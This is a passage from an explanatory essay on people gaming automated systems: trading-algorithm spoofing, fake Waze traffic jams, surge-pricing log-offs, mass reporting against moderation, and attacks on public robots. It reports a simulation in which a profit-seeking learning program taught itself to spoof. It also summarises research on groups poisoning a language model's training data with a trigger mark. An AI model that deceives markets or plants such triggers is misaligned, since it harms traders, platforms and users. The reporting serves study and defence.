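All five judges agreed that the men had given misleading signals and created artificial prices, which met the wording of the ban on market manipulation. The majority still acquitted them, on the principle that courts should not punish conduct the legislature never meant to make criminal. Expert witnesses had testified that the market generally accepted this kind of trading. The men had traded openly, in small amounts, and had done little harm to anyone but Timber Hill, which eventually fixed its program. Judge Webster, who wrote for the majority and had some doubt about its conclusion, added that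 a firm may decide that a few losses to clever opponents are cheaper than a better program. She was uneasy about using criminal law to stop other investors from adapting to such a program.

Judge Tønder, for the minority, thought that the men should have reported the flaw to the regulator instead of exploiting it for months. He rejected the comparison with taking advantage of a bad trader, because a person who kept losing money this way would soon stop, while the program could not learn from its losses and went on quoting wrong prices until its owner noticed.

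This is a good point about automated systems in general, since a flaw in one can remain exploitable by anyone who finds it. The majority's argument still seems stronger to me on these facts, because the two men took a real risk on every purchase and sometimes lost money. Coscia designed his programs so that his large orders would carry almost no risk. Timber Hill's program also misjudged genuine purchases, whereas the programs Coscia fooled were reacting to purchases he never meant to make.

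### Spoofing in simulated markets

Researchers can more easily isolate the effect of spoofing in a simulated market, where they can run the same trading day with and without it. *Learning Not to Spoof* (2023) describes a market with 1,010 artificial traders. Of these, 500 place random orders around a private estimate of the asset's value, and another 500 trade whenever the price moves away from their own estimates. The other ten are fast traders that predict short-term price moves from the order book.

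A hand-written spoofing program made money in this market under every setting tested, at the expense of the traders that read the order book. Their losses grew with the size of the false orders, up to a limit. Smaller false orders provoked less reaction and earned the spoofer less. The other thousand traders do not read the book, so false orders can mislead them only through the price.

A trading firm could therefore protect itself by ignoring the order book, but it would also lose the information in the honest orders. Partial defences have similar drawbacks. Fewer than 1% of Coscia's large orders stayed open for more than a second, compared with 65% of those from other high-frequency traders. A program that disregarded orders less than a second old would have ignored nearly all of his decoys, but it would also have ignored about a third of the other firms' large orders and reacted late to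 the rest. It would not have protected against Sarao, whose orders stayed in the book for minutes.

In a further experiment, a learning program replaced the hand-written spoofer. Its only goal was profit, and it learned to spoof without being told to. Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard had already used the same kind of trial-and-error learning in *Learning Unfair Trading* (2015) to model what encourages traders to spoof. These results show that a firm can end up with a spoofing program without asking for one. However, a simulation with ten order-book readers is much simpler than a real exchange, so we can't use it to estimate how often real trading programs learn to spoof.

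### Has punishment reduced spoofing?

Institutions that used essay scorers and résumé screeners mostly had to defend their own software, but with spoofing the state also punishes the people who deceive the software. Firms can be liable as well as individuals. The CFTC (2017) fined Citigroup's trading arm $25 million because five of its traders placed more than 2,500 spoof orders in Treasury futures over 18 months and the firm failed to supervise them. JPMorgan settled a spoofing case in 2020.

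It is hard to tell whether the ban on spoofing has worked. The number of prosecutions depends on how hard regulators look as well as how much spoofing there is, and nobody can count the spoofers who escape notice. The individual cases from the early years are not encouraging. Coscia began spoofing just after the ban took effect, and Sarao continued until April 2015, more than six months after a grand jury indicted Coscia.

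Financial penalties may not be enough to deter spoofing. Sarao had to give up the gains the court said he had made and pay a penalty of exactly twice that amount, for a total of three times his gains. On those terms, leaving aside prison and the trading ban, spoofing is profitable on average for anyone whose chance of being caught is below one in three. The risk of prison makes it much less attractive to individuals, but companies cannot be imprisoned.

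Careful spoofers are also harder to detect. Coscia stood out because his small orders were more than 400 times as likely to trade as his large ones. A spoofer who used less extreme sizes and accepted a few unwanted trades would look much more like an ordinary trader who cancels a lot. The ban has probably made the crudest spoofing riskier and may have pushed some traders towards subtler versions.

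Learning programs make the American rule harder to apply, because prosecutors have to prove that someone intended to cancel the orders. Prosecutors had a programmer's testimony against Coscia, and the CFTC had emails against Sarao, but a program that discovers spoofing in pursuit of profit may leave no such evidence. European rules depend more on the effect of the orders. Finanstilsynet's *Vedtak om overtredelsesgebyr*, a decision by Norway's financial regulator, quotes an EU regulation covering algorithmic orders that mislead the market and make genuine orders harder to identify. Under the American rule, a firm that finds its program spoofing has to stop it or risk prosecution, but it may be able to say it did not know if it never checks.

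## Drivers and residents who manipulate platforms and navigation apps

Navigation apps and gig-work platforms, like trading programs, respond to many people at once. According to NDTV, Google Maps estimates traffic from how many phones are on a street and how fast they are moving. If there are many and they are slow, it colours the street red and recommends other routes. Waze, which Google owns, also lets users report accidents, police and other obstacles. Users of these apps therefore control two signals, the movement of their phones and the reports they file.

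Work platforms react to other signals. Uber and Lyft use surge pricing, raising fares when an area has too few drivers to meet demand, and drivers control whether their own app is on. Amazon Flex, through which people deliver Amazon orders in their own cars, favours drivers whose phones are close to the pick-up point. Food delivery apps such as DoorDash offer couriers orders at a stated price, which they can accept or decline. *Pricing with Tips in Three-Sided Delivery Platforms* (2025) describes couriers choosing among orders based on the platform's pay, the tip and the cost of the trip.

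### False traffic jams

In 2013 Nimrod Partush, a doctoral student at the Technion in Israel, joked to his supervisor, Eran Yahav, that they could beat the traffic into Tel Aviv by making Waze report a jam on the Coastal Highway. The app would then send other drivers to Route 4 and leave the highway clear. According to NoCamels (2014), Yahav later suggested that Partush assign the problem to two students, Shir Yadid and Meital Ben Sinai, as part of their studies.

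In *Exploiting Social Navigation*, Ben Sinai, Partush and colleagues (2015) tried to fake a traffic jam by running many copies of the Waze app on a server, each with its own account and a false location. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack, in which one person creates many identities to gain undue influence. The first attempts failed. Waze ignored false drivers who stood still, presumably because people often open the app before they set off. It also ignored slow ones, because everybody drove slowly on the campus test road. Waze seemed to compare a road's current speed with its usual speed, and the jam appeared only after the team accounted for this.

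Fifteen false drivers were enough to make Waze show a jam and change its suggested route across the campus from 1.5 km to 1.6 km, which took a minute longer. The jam stayed on the map for about 20 minutes after the false drivers had stopped. Gravé-Lazi reported in *Technion students find way to hack Waze, create fake traffic jams* that it lasted for hours and diverted motorists. The team's own paper documents only the changed suggestion, and the team had picked the campus to avoid disturbing major roads.

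*Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services* (2015) examines the same weakness on a larger scale. It describes "ghost riders", software scripts that Waze's servers accept as real phones. Enough of them could outweigh all the genuine users in an area. They could also follow individual drivers all day unnoticed, which the researchers tested on their own vehicles.

In 2020 the artist Simon Weckert pulled 99 second-hand smartphones along a street in a handcart. Weckert (2020) says in *Google Maps Hacks* that this turned a green street red on Google Maps and so sent cars another way. According to Android Authority, each phone had its own SIM card and was using Maps to navigate. The false jam disappeared if the cart stopped or a car drove past at normal speed, so the trick needed an empty street, where there would have been few drivers to divert. NDTV cautioned that Weckert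 had shared so little detail that he could have faked the whole thing. Google replied that it loved seeing "creative uses of Google Maps".

The passing car also points to a problem with the original plan. On a busy highway, data from thousands of genuine phones would contradict the false data, so faking a jam there would probably take far more than 15 false drivers.

Residents who want through traffic off their street have tried an easier method, reporting obstacles that don't exist. In the Technion team's tests, such reports had no effect on the routes Waze suggested. An obstacle appeared on the map for about 20 minutes, or longer if other users confirmed it, and drivers decided for themselves what to do about it. The team thought that several reports along one road might still put people off, so a few neighbours who confirmed one another's reports could perhaps have discouraged some drivers.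 The team did not test false reports of a closed road, which might have had more effect, because it judged the risk to real users too great.

The Technion jam and the ghost riders were demonstrations, and Weckert's handcart was a performance. Only the residents tried to divert real traffic for their own benefit, and the tests suggest that they would have diverted little of it.

Yahav and Partush told Waze about the attack. Hayadan's *Female students at the Technion carried out a cyber attack on "Waze"* reports that Waze's vice president for operations said the company was looking into ways to prevent such attacks. The team recommended checking each user's phone number and comparing the location a phone reports with the mobile mast it is using. Either check would make simulated drivers much more expensive, but neither would have stopped Weckert, because his phones had real SIM cards and were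 physically in the street.

### Switching off together at the airport

In May 2019 the Washington television station WJLA reported that 120 to 150 Uber and Lyft drivers gathered in a parking lot outside Reagan National Airport, sometimes for hours, to wait for the evening rush. According to the report, *Uber, Lyft Drivers Manipulate Fares at Reagan National Causing Artificial Price Surges*, they all switched off their apps for a minute or two several times a night. The software registered a shortage of drivers and raised the fare, and the drivers switched their apps back on to collect it.

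*Uber, Lyft drivers coordinate to manipulate surge pricing at Virginia airport* (Youn, 2019) quotes a driver who said that they did this five minutes before a plane landed and that the surge reached $10, $12 or sometimes $19. Nobody outside the companies has checked those figures. If they are right, 100 passengers would pay an extra $1,000 per round at a $10 surge, but a driver who waited two hours for one of those fares would gain at most $5 an hour.

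The parking lot made it easier for drivers to cooperate, because they could see and talk to one another and all knew when the planes landed. If 20 of the 130 drivers had left their apps on, they would have taken the first passengers at the normal fare and the shortage would have been smaller. Lior Zalmanson, a researcher at the University of Haifa, told Youn that his team had found drivers trying the same thing in 2016 and 2017 by arranging online to avoid certain areas.

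Lyft said the behaviour violated its guidelines and could lead to drivers losing their accounts. Uber said it was "neither widespread or permissible" and that the company had technical safeguards against it. Zalmanson thought that only Uber could tell with near certainty which surges were artificial. Uber's statement included no figures, so its claim that the behaviour was not widespread is hard to assess.

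### Phones in trees

In September 2020, smartphones were hanging from trees near Amazon delivery stations and Whole Foods shops in the Chicago suburbs. Bloomberg's *Amazon Drivers Are Hanging Smartphones in Trees to Get More Work* (2020) reports that drivers synced their own phones with the ones in the trees and waited nearby. According to Oddity Central, Amazon's system could locate a phone to within about 20 feet, so a phone hanging by the door could get an offer before drivers parked a block away. Boffo Socko's *Read Amazon Drivers Are Hanging Smartphones in Trees to Get More Work* (2020) notes that some drivers suspected a middleman was running the phones and charging for routes.

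The drivers were competing for deliveries that paid as little as $15, plus any tip, during a pandemic that had put many people out of work. There is no reliable figure for how many deliveries drivers got by using the phones. An Amazon spokesperson told Business Insider that the story was inaccurate and the method ineffective, but Amazon also promised its drivers that it would investigate.

A later Bloomberg report, *Amazon Drivers Say Smartphones-In-Trees Scheme Has Been Thwarted*, suggests that the system did change, although Amazon would not confirm it. A person familiar with the system said that a few lines of code would be enough to change it. A driver in Tennessee who lived next to a Whole Foods stopped getting the offers he or she had received every morning. If Amazon's fix was to give less weight to how close drivers were, it also penalised those who really were nearby.

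### Declining low offers on DoorDash

In 2019 two DoorDash drivers, Dave Levy and Nikos Kanelopoulos, started a campaign called #DeclineNow. They believed that when a driver declined an order, the app offered it to another driver for slightly more, perhaps 25 cents. They asked drivers to decline everything under $7.

Computer scientists have since built a model of the campaign. A driver who takes part declines any order that pays less than a threshold τ, and every other driver accepts anything. Each order starts at a base pay r and goes to a random idle driver. If that driver declines, the pay rises by δ and the order goes to a random idle driver again, who may be the same one. The number of refusals needed to reach the threshold is

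Z = (τ − r) ÷ δ

With a threshold of $7, a base pay of $4 and steps of 25 cents, an order must be declined 12 times to reach the threshold, so Z is 12. If a share q of the idle drivers take part, the chance that the order reaches $7 and goes to one of them is q¹³, because all 13 offers must go to participants. That is about 1 in 8,000 at q = 0.5 and about 25% at q = 0.9. Drivers outside the campaign take the remaining orders, and earn more on them because participants' earlier refusals raised the pay. At q = 0.9 they collect an average of $1.14 per order above the base pay without refusing any themselves.

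The result depends heavily on how many drivers are around. Suppose one order comes in every minute and takes half an hour to deliver. With 30 drivers or fewer, at most one is idle when an order arrives, so a driver who declines gets the same order back at a higher price, until it reaches $7. At two orders an hour, a participant earns $6 an hour more than a driver who accepts everything. A six-mile delivery costs about $3.60 in fuel and wear, which leaves 40 cents from a $4 order and $3.40 from a $7 one.

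With more than 30 drivers, some are always idle, and participants may wait while others take the orders they declined. Drivers as a group still earn more in the model, regardless of their number, but those who decline orders can do worse than those who don't. Participants could reduce the surplus of drivers by working in shifts, which takes more organising than declining orders. The model also assumes that customers never cancel and that the company never changes its rule.

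There is little field evidence that drivers can raise offers by refusing them. In a test by drivers in a Facebook group, those who accepted everything earned $12.41 an hour before costs, and those who declined low offers earned $21.15. This shows that being selective pays, but not that refusals raised the offers, since selective drivers could have earned more just by leaving the bad orders to others. In 2023 James Farrar, a campaigner for gig workers, gave a more direct example, saying that refusing one Deliveroo job for 90 minutes had raised the offer from £6.04 to £9.20. That supports the drivers' theory about how these apps work, but an extra £3.16 is poor pay for 90 minutes of waiting unless the driver has other work in the meantime.

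Refusing an order raises the pay only for that order, and the company still sets the base pay. Instacart, a grocery delivery platform, cut its minimum from $7 to $4 an order in 2023, according to a Business Insider article cited in *Pricing, Matching, and Bundling* (2026). A commenter in a #DeclineNow group complained that the companies keep bringing in new people who don't know any better and accept the low offers.

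### How small a group can be

The Reagan National drivers needed nearly everyone in the lot to take part, but much smaller groups may be able to influence a system that learns from its users' data. Research on strategic classification usually considers how an institution can anticipate individuals who game its rule. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) instead models a group that anticipates how a company will train its software and whose members change their own data together.

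Suppose that a freelancing site trains a program to label résumés, and a group wants it to connect some harmless mark, such as an unusual character, with the label "highly qualified". Everyone in the group adds the mark to their résumé and gets the résumé into the training data under that label. The group succeeds to the extent that the trained program gives the label to anyone who adds the mark. Hardt and colleagues prove that

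S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α) ÷ α) × Δ × ξ − ε ÷ (1 − ε)

- S(α) is the probability that a randomly chosen person who adds the mark gets the label the group wants.
- α is the group's share of all the people in the training data.
- ξ (xi) is the largest share of ordinary résumés that would carry the mark anyway.
- Δ (delta) measures how badly the label fits marked résumés without the group's help. It is the largest gap in probability between the most likely label and the one the group wants, so it can't exceed 1.
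- ε (epsilon) measures how far the program falls short of the best possible one for its training data. It is 0 for a perfect learner.

A small group can succeed because the program looks for the most common label among résumés with the mark. The group only has to outnumber the other people who have the mark, and there are few of them if the mark is rare. If one ordinary résumé in 10,000 has the mark, a group making up 1% of the data succeeds at least 99% of the time, and a group making up 0.1% succeeds at least 90% of the time. If one in 100 has the mark, the formula guarantees the 1% group a success rate of only 1%. These figures assume the worst case for the label (Δ = 1) and a perfect learner.

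People usually can't choose their own labels, so Hardt and colleagues prove a weaker bound for groups in which only members who already have the right label add the mark. They tested both methods by training a language model to tag IT skills, in more than 2,000 runs on almost 30,000 real résumés from a freelancing platform. Nearly perfect success took fewer than 100 altered résumés when members could change both résumé and label, and a few hundred when they could change only the résumé.

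The researchers ran these experiments on their own copies of the data, and a company that noticed a strange character in 100 résumés could delete it. The bound also doesn't cover the airport or the DoorDash campaign, because surge pricing and repeated offers react to what drivers are doing now, regardless of what the company may have learned from earlier data. Drivers working against such a rule have to outnumber the other drivers in that place at that time.

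Later work examines why collective action is hard to organise. In experiments reported in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025), a group's success rate fell from almost 100% to nearly 25% when a second group was also trying to influence the model. This could be a serious problem outside the laboratory, since *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) notes that real campaigns have tended to split into groups with different sizes and strategies. *Sync or Sink* (2025) summarises field research on online campaigns, whose organisers struggle to coordinate people on different kinds of device and to teach them what to do. The research helps explain why such campaigns stay small, but it doesn't measure what participants earn.

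### Bargaining and its costs

Drivers who do this say they are bargaining the only way they can. Those at Reagan National complained that Uber kept 35% to 40% of the fare and that their pay no longer covered their expenses. Drive United, an informal drivers' union, told Youn that members were finding ways to work together "within Uber and Lyft's terms", though both companies dispute that the practice complies. Lyft said that most drivers averaged $20 an hour. Uber later told WUSA9 that drivers in the region earned over $32 an hour "while active on the app", a figure that may exclude the hours in the parking lot. Delivery pay looks lower. *Pricing with Tips in Three-Sided Delivery Platforms* cites average net earnings of $9.87 an hour in 2022 for food couriers outside California, by the higher of two measures.

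The argument is strongest for #DeclineNow. A driver who declines a $4 offer is honestly telling the company that she will not do the job for $4, and the app itself lets her decline. It is doubtful that this even counts as a failure of the system, since an app that raises its offer until someone accepts is presumably working as DoorDash designed it. Open strikes are also honest. A week before the airport story, drivers around the world switched off their apps for some or all of a day to protest about pay. The drivers at the airport also logged off, but they created a false impression, because they were sitting outside the terminal and wanted the work. Their log-offs resemble spoofing in that respect, but they were not hidden from competing drivers, since everyone in the lot could join in and share the gain.

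Passengers paid the higher fares. The law firm Klaproth Law describes the log-offs as collusion and the shortage as fraudulent. A traveller who pays an extra $19 to get home from the airport has no say in what Uber pays its drivers, but when a strike cancels a train, its passengers have no say in rail workers' pay either. Customers can also lose out when couriers are selective about orders. In 2023 the New York Post published a courier's account of accepting orders only in wealthy areas, where tips are good, which presumably leaves people elsewhere waiting longer for their food.

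Hanging phones in trees is harder to defend as bargaining, because it did not raise Amazon's pay and took deliveries from other drivers. A driver who had been watching the scheme told Bloomberg that Amazon should make sure it treated all drivers fairly.

Residents who report fake accidents to divert traffic may have a reasonable complaint, but drivers who believe the reports will usually take another street nearby, where residents did not agree to the extra cars. Ben Sinai and colleagues quote a critic who considered their false jam "no different than physically going out and blocking a major roadway". The comparison would fit the plan for the Coastal Highway, but it is unfair to their test, which took place on a campus road.

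## Mass reporting against automated moderation

Social media platforms rely on users to flag hate speech, pornography and spam, which takes only a few taps, and the company then decides whether to remove the post. Some groups abuse this feature through mass reporting to silence a critic or a rival.

### How a complaint leads to a removal

Software usually reviews a post before any person does. TikTok says its automated review removes suspected violations or passes them to moderators, and that a post gets additional review if it becomes popular or someone reports it. Instagram's models remove some posts and send others to human reviewers. Reporting a post queues it for one of these checks.

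Each removed post can also count against the account. YouTube closes a channel after three strikes for breaking its rules. According to Viet Tan (2023), a Vietnamese pro-democracy group, one strike on Facebook reduces how widely a page's posts circulate, and a third puts the page at risk of deletion. Each strike lasts a year. Attackers who cannot get an account removed directly can therefore try to get enough of its posts removed.

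Instagram tells users that the number of reports doesn't determine whether it removes something. YouTube told users in 2022 that once its reviewers had found no violation, "no amount of reporting will change that". Neither company says in these statements how many reports it takes to trigger a review, or to restrict an account before anyone has looked at it.

Outsiders have to infer reporting thresholds from what happens to accounts. In *The Insta-mafia*, an investigation for the research group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril concluded that Facebook, Instagram's owner, suspended Instagram accounts after several reports of certain kinds. Stronger evidence comes from the company itself, now called Meta, which alleges in a lawsuit described by Court Watch that a man named Qibaa got Instagram accounts banned simply by filing false reports. Instagram disabled the accounts on the same day and restored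 some of them that day too. The speed suggests that software made the decision, but it doesn't show how many reports were needed.

Repeated reports can get an innocent post removed even if no program counts them. Suppose every report leads to a new review, and each review wrongly removes an innocent post 2% of the time. If the errors are independent, an innocent post reported 30 times has only about a 55% chance of staying up. YouTube's policy of keeping its first finding would prevent this, but attackers can instead report many posts once each. At the same error rate, an account with 150 innocent posts, each reported once, has about a 58% chance of getting at least three strikes.

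### Counting and weighting complaints

If a platform automatically removes any post that 20 accounts have reported, 30 coordinated accounts can remove any post they like. The same rule can also take down a video of a killing before a moderator sees it. Raising the threshold to 100 would stop this group but leave the video up for longer, and the group could create more accounts, much as researchers created fake phones on Waze.

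The platform could instead give each report a weight between 0 and 1, equal to the share of that account's past reports that proved right, and remove a post when

w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ ≥ 4

Here w₁ is the weight of the first account to report the post, w₂ that of the second, and so on. Thirty accounts with a weight of 0.05 each total 1.5, which is not enough to remove the post. Five accounts with a weight of 0.9 each total 4.5, which is enough, so a few reliable people can get a harmful post removed quickly.

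Facebook has disclosed a milder version of this for reports of false news. In 2018, Tessa Lyons of Facebook told the Washington Post, as quoted by Boing Boing, that the company might give more weight to people whose earlier reports fact-checkers had confirmed. The score was one of many signals that helped decide which stories to review, so it did not remove anything by itself.

Attackers would respond to weighting by building up good records. Obvious spam is easy to find, so an account could report spam correctly nine times out of ten and earn a weight of 0.9. Five such accounts could remove an innocent post. If the platform discovered the mistake, each account's record would fall to 9 out of 11, or about 0.82, and the five would still total 4.09, enough for a second removal. Their weights would then drop to 0.75, for a total of 3.75, and each account would need three more correct reports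 before a third removal. In the long run, each account would need four correct reports for every false one, which is easy if spam is plentiful.

This calculation assumes that the platform finds out it was wrong. If the target never appeals, or the appeal fails, the false report counts as correct and the attackers' weights go up.

New accounts are also hard to score because they have no record. If each started with a weight of 0.5, eight could remove any post. Lowering the starting weight to 0.05 would raise that number to 80, but it would also leave honest newcomers with almost no influence. Attackers can avoid the scoring by tampering with the evidence so that even a careful reviewer decides wrongly.

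### Government supporters in Vietnam

The Vietnamese campaigns are the best documented. Viet Tan's *Vietnam Blocks Dissident Facebook Pages Through Fake Abuse Reports* (2014) describes activists' complaints that mass abuse reports had triggered the automatic shutdown of dissidents' Facebook pages. In 2017 state media announced Force 47, a military unit with a staff of 10,000 to fight "wrong views" online, and a private Facebook group called E47 appeared the same day. Outsiders don't know whether the army ran the group, but soldiers and police officers were among its most active members.

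Reporters gained access to E47, a group of over 3,400 members, for The Intercept's *Facebook Lets Vietnam’s Cyberarmy Target Dissidents, Rejecting a Celebrity’s Plea* (2020). One member would name a target, and the others would flag its posts for offences such as threats of violence or promoting suicide. In some campaigns, members also left violent or pornographic comments on the target's page to create a real violation. Facebook locked the page of the Association of Brave Writers, a dissident group, soon after one such campaign. The page came back months later, but the association moved to another website because Facebook had penalised it so often. Members also passed critics' details to the police, and posts in the group celebrated several detentions.

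A Facebook manager told the singer Mai Khoi, who had lobbied the company for two years, that it could do little because E47's members were not hiding who they were. Facebook had designed its rules against coordinated campaigns to deal with fake identities. The Intercept suspected that the company also had a motive to accept the removals, since it publishes a count of posts it restricts under local law, and removals under its own rules attract less notice. If Facebook had welcomed the removals, they would not be failures of its system. Its later actions are evidence that it did not welcome them, although they came after years of complaints.

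In July 2021, Facebook removed E47 after questions from Reuters. A company source told Reuters that this was one of Facebook's largest takedowns for mass reporting, but many accounts linked to Force 47 stayed up because their owners used real names (Cyprus Mail, 2021). That December, *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report* (Gleicher, 2021) announced the removal of another Vietnamese network, which had filed hundreds and sometimes thousands of complaints against individual targets. Meta's full report, as quoted by Hack Liberty, adds that the network often made its fake accounts look like its targets' accounts and then accused the targets of impersonation.

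In *The Vietnamese military has a troll army and Facebook is its weapon*, Keeton-Olsen (2023) reports that activists said the harassment never stopped. Viet Tan's figures for the same year suggest how much damage it could do. Facebook gave the group's page ten strikes and reversed eight of them on review. The first strike was for promoting suicide, over a post that asked why police so often blamed suicide for deaths in custody. The page's daily reach fell from 3.3 million people to under a million, and to about 100,000 when it had three strikes at once.

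Viet Tan cannot see who reported it, and Facebook's classifiers might have made some of these mistakes without any reports. But other accounts kept sharing several of the same posts without interruption. A classifier scanning for those posts by itself would probably have caught the copies too, so complaints about the page are the more likely trigger.

### Bans for sale

Some people mass-report accounts for money. Kaspersky's *Instagram ban attacks block users for no reason* cites a price of $5 to $60 for having an account banned, and as much as $3,500 to $4,000 for getting one restored. Some victims receive an offer of help within minutes of the ban. If one victim in 50 paid $3,500, restorations would bring in an average of $70 per ban, more than the $60 top price for the ban itself.

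Kayser-Bril followed a few dozen teenagers, apparently mostly in Iraq and Saudi Arabia, who used free scripts to report Instagram accounts hundreds of times each. One said he persuaded the company that suspended accounts were his, then sold them for $20 to $50 each. The journalists saw the name of a Dutch teenager with more than 20,000 followers on the group's target list and talked to her. She lost her account two days later.

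A seller known as OBN worked on a larger scale, according to ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom. He claimed to have made about $300,000 from banning and unbanning accounts. His methods included filing false reports, posing as his targets, and hacking into accounts to post offensive material. In the hacking cases, the moderation system was judging real violations. More than half a dozen people with over 45 million followers between them said they had lost accounts shortly after he threatened them. Danii Banks, a model with almost 8 million followers, estimated that she lost $300,000 in income.

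Meta admitted that OBN had short-term success in abusing its reporting systems, but said that he mostly deceived people by claiming powers he didn't have. Both could be true, because a seller can take credit for any ban, including one that software would have imposed anyway, and a frightened customer has no way to check.

### Suspicion on TikTok

Black, transgender and Jewish TikTok creators told the Los Angeles Times that they suspected organised groups of reporting them because of their identity or what they said about politics (*‘I need my girlfriend off TikTok’*, 2021). Neither the creators nor the reporters could see the complaints. TikTok denied that mass reporting made removal automatic or even more likely.

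One developer of a mass-reporting tool said that it worked only against videos that broke the rules, while another claimed that his could remove innocent videos until TikTok fixed a bug. Allen Polyakov, who streams video games, had somewhat better evidence of mass reporting than most victims. TikTok removed footage of him playing Fortnite, labeling it nudity or sexual activity, and strangers came into his live streams to boast that they had reported him.

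Even researchers with access to a campaign's accounts can struggle to show that it worked. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Reporting for Duty* describes a Pakistani network that reported critics of Islam and the government. Facebook suspended the network, which included 453 Facebook accounts and 103 pages, in August 2020. The researchers identified 208 suspended profiles that the network had targeted. According to Clarion India's *Facebook Takes Down Network of Accounts Flagging Content Critical of Pakistan*, they could not tell whether the reports had caused those suspensions, because many of the profiles seemed to have broken Facebook's rules on names.

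Moderation software also makes many mistakes when no hostile user is involved. OECD's *Instagram AI Moderation Triggers Mass Account Bans and User Outcry* (2025) describes thousands of Instagram accounts that automated moderation banned or suspended by mistake, often with no clear explanation. Someone who loses an account this way may well blame a rival for reporting it.

The most recent allegations are also uncertain. In March 2026, Inform Africa reported that Ethiopian creators blamed mass reporting for sudden suspensions, often during rivalries with other creators. TikTok replied, in a statement published with Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Ethiopia*, that it acts on violations, not the number of reports, and that the article relied on a few anecdotes. It also said it had restored fewer than 5% of the videos it removed worldwide between October and December 2025.

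That figure is weak evidence about mass reporting, because it covers every removal and includes only the mistakes that TikTok corrected. If campaigns caused 1% of removals and TikTok later reversed half of those, the campaigns would raise the figure by only half a percentage point.

### False copyright claims in Tanzania

A single convincing copyright complaint can be enough to get material removed, because an American law, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, protects platforms from lawsuits if they promptly remove material after a valid notice. In 2020, supporters of Tanzania's ruling party copied activists' tweets onto websites, dated the copies earlier than the originals, and reported the originals to Twitter as copyright violations. Stanford's *The New Copyright Trolls* reports that at least two activists temporarily lost their accounts, and that Twitter later suspended 268 accounts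 in the network.

One target was Kigogo, an anonymous whistleblower with nearly 400,000 followers. Twitter suspended the account shortly before the October 2020 election, after more than 300 complaints. To contest them, Kigogo would have had to give an address and phone number, which Twitter would pass to the complainant. Kigogo refused, believing that Tanzanian intelligence was behind the complaints and wanted those details. According to the BBC's *Tanzania 'using Twitter's copyright policy to silence activists'*, the account was offline for 12 days in total and came back after the journalist Maria Sarungi Tsehai wrote an open letter to Twitter's chief executive.

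Governments can also openly demand that a platform block an account. In December 2025 Meta blocked Sarungi Tsehai's own Instagram account in Tanzania by legal order, at the request of the country's communications regulator, according to Media Rights Agenda's *MRA, International Coalition Demand Accountability for Post-Election Human Rights Violations in Tanzania*. Meta did this knowingly, so it was not a moderation failure, and better checks on complaints would not have helped her.

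### Appeals, trusted flaggers and European law

Appeals correct many mistakes, but often too late. Polyakov won most of his appeals, but they took 48 to 72 hours, and by then the trend his video belonged to might have passed. After Facebook reversed a strike against Viet Tan, the group's reach took several days to recover. Viet Tan could also talk to Meta's staff directly, which most Vietnamese users cannot. Trista Hendren, a publisher of feminist books in Norway, told Kayser-Bril that official procedures had never helped her and that only personal contacts at Facebook had.

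Viet Tan wants Meta to wait until an appeal is decided before penalizing a page, even if it takes the reported post down in the meantime. This would remove much of the incentive to file false reports. It would also let real offenders keep their audience while they appealed, so a platform would have to decide appeals quickly or limit the protection to pages that attackers repeatedly target.

Trusted flaggers are people or organisations whose reports a platform reviews first. Google's *Transparency Report* explains that YouTube gives priority to members of its flagging programme because a larger share of their reports lead to action, although its staff judge the videos by the same rules. This helps genuine complaints get through a flooded queue, but it doesn't protect someone whom thousands of ordinary accounts have reported.

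Article 23 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires platforms to stop processing notices for a reasonable period from anyone who "frequently" submits "manifestly unfounded" ones, after a warning. That should catch a teenager whose script files hundreds of reports from one account, but a large group can spread the reports among its members. If a campaign needs 30 reports per target, 3,400 members could attack 113 targets before anyone had to file a second report.

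The article also covers only notices of illegal content, so it may not apply to a false complaint that a page breaks Facebook's own rule on spam. The notices must be "manifestly" unfounded, which presumably excludes a complaint that fools the reviewer, such as an impersonation claim backed by a convincing fake. The law protects people in the EU, but most of the documented political targets have been elsewhere.

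When the act was still a proposal, Kayser-Bril doubted that this mechanism would change much. Tiemo Wölken, a member of the European Parliament, told him that it gave platforms little incentive to stop "removing first and asking questions later". The final act gives users a right to appeal within the platform and then to an outside body, free or for a nominal fee, which addresses an early worry that only people with money could use it.

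Platforms must now publish how many suspensions they impose under Article 23. A rising number could mean that they are catching more abusers or that there are more abusers. It would be more useful to know whether platforms reverse removals more often for heavily reported posts than for posts that few people reported. A much higher reversal rate for heavily reported posts would suggest that mass reporting still works.

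## Attacks on public robots and driverless taxis

One person can make a robot or driverless car fail by standing in front of it, as when a taxi blocks a street because someone will not get out of its way. Attacks that only damage the machine, such as slashing a tyre, are vandalism but not user-triggered failures, because they don't manipulate its software.

### hitchBOT and the robot in the shopping centre

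hitchBOT was a child-sized robot that Canadian researchers built as a social experiment. It could not move on its own and depended on strangers to give it lifts. According to HeraldNet's *Hitchhiking robot destroyed in Philadelphia* (2015), it had crossed Canada in 26 days the year before. It set out from Massachusetts on 17 July 2015, and on 1 August someone in Philadelphia damaged it beyond repair. Its makers did not know who had done it or why, Fox Business' *Hitchhiking robot on cross-country trip in US meets its demise* reports, and they did not plan to press charges. The case says little about motives, and there was no software failure, since somebody simply broke the robot.

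Researchers in Japan learned more by watching the abuse directly. For *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots*, published the same year, they had a wheeled humanoid robot patrol a shopping centre in Osaka. When people blocked its path, it asked them to let it through. Children often refused to move, and some swore at the robot, kicked it or punched it.

The researchers built a statistical model of when people would abuse the robot. It estimated the risk from how long people had been interacting with the robot, how crowded the area was, and whether the people nearby were taller or shorter than 1.4 metres, a proxy for age. The robot combined this estimate with a simulation of how pedestrians move, and if abuse seemed likely, it headed for taller people or a busier area. Abuse became less common in the shopping centre when the robot used the model.

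The method relies on nearby adults to discourage the children, so it would not help against adult attackers on an empty street. The robot also has to interrupt its patrol to escape, so children can still disrupt its work without touching it.

In a companion study, the researchers interviewed 23 children aged five to nine who had seriously abused the robot. Most were curious about how it would react or enjoyed abusing it, although they thought of it as humanlike. About half believed it could perceive the abuse.

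### The crossing game

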